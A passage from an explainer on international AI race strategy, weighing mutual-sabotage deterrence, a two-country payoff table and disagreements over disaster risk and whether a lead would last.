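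Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage each other's projects. This is easier while frontier AI needs huge data centres. It would become much harder if better algorithms let a small, hidden data centre do the same work. They rate the risk of war under this strategy as high.

MAIM's supporters hope that the fear of sabotage will eventually persuade governments to accept inspections, so that each can prove its projects are harmless. Deterrence could then lead to the kind of agreement they now consider unrealistic. The transition would be dangerous, though, because a government might mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat and attack it.

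### Which beliefs matter most

In the two-country game, the choice between racing and restraint depends heavily on beliefs about danger and winning. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for evenly matched countries. An agreement is still worth 4 points to each country.

| Assumption | Points for each if both race | Points for racing alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
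| Original game | 1 | 8 | Both want an agreement, but cheating pays |
| Disaster a tenth as likely | 4.6 | 9.8 | Both prefer to race |
| Disaster four times as likely | −11 | 2 | Both want an agreement, and cheating doesn't pay |
| Winning worth 20 | 6 | 18 | Both prefer to race |
| Lead soon fades (winner gets 6, loser 4) | 1 | 4 | Both want an agreement, and cheating gains nothing |

Advocates of racing and advocates of a halt disagree most about how likely a disaster is. Someone who thinks it is very unlikely can reasonably race even with only a 50 percent chance of winning. Barnett and Scher think it is very likely, so they see little point in winning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the choice of whether to race with one made before the first nuclear test, when the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that governments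 in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10 percent.

The value of winning depends partly on how bad it would be to lose. Anthropic argues that if China's government led in AI, it could automate repression and gain a military advantage. Fear of losing makes an even race less attractive, because each side might lose, but it also makes being the only country to keep an agreement more frightening. If losing subtracted 10 points in the original game, each country would expect −4 if both raced and −12 if it held back while the other raced. Both would want an agreement even more, but would also need much better proof that the other was complying.

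People also disagree about whether a lead would last. Amodei thinks a temporary lead might become permanent because AI systems can help build better ones, but he says this is unclear. Chinese researchers can learn from published work and released models, which should shorten a lead, while an American advantage in chips and greater secrecy should lengthen it. In the game, countries have much less reason to cheat if a lead would be short. A country that expects a lead to be permanent has to trust the inspections, or its rival, far more.
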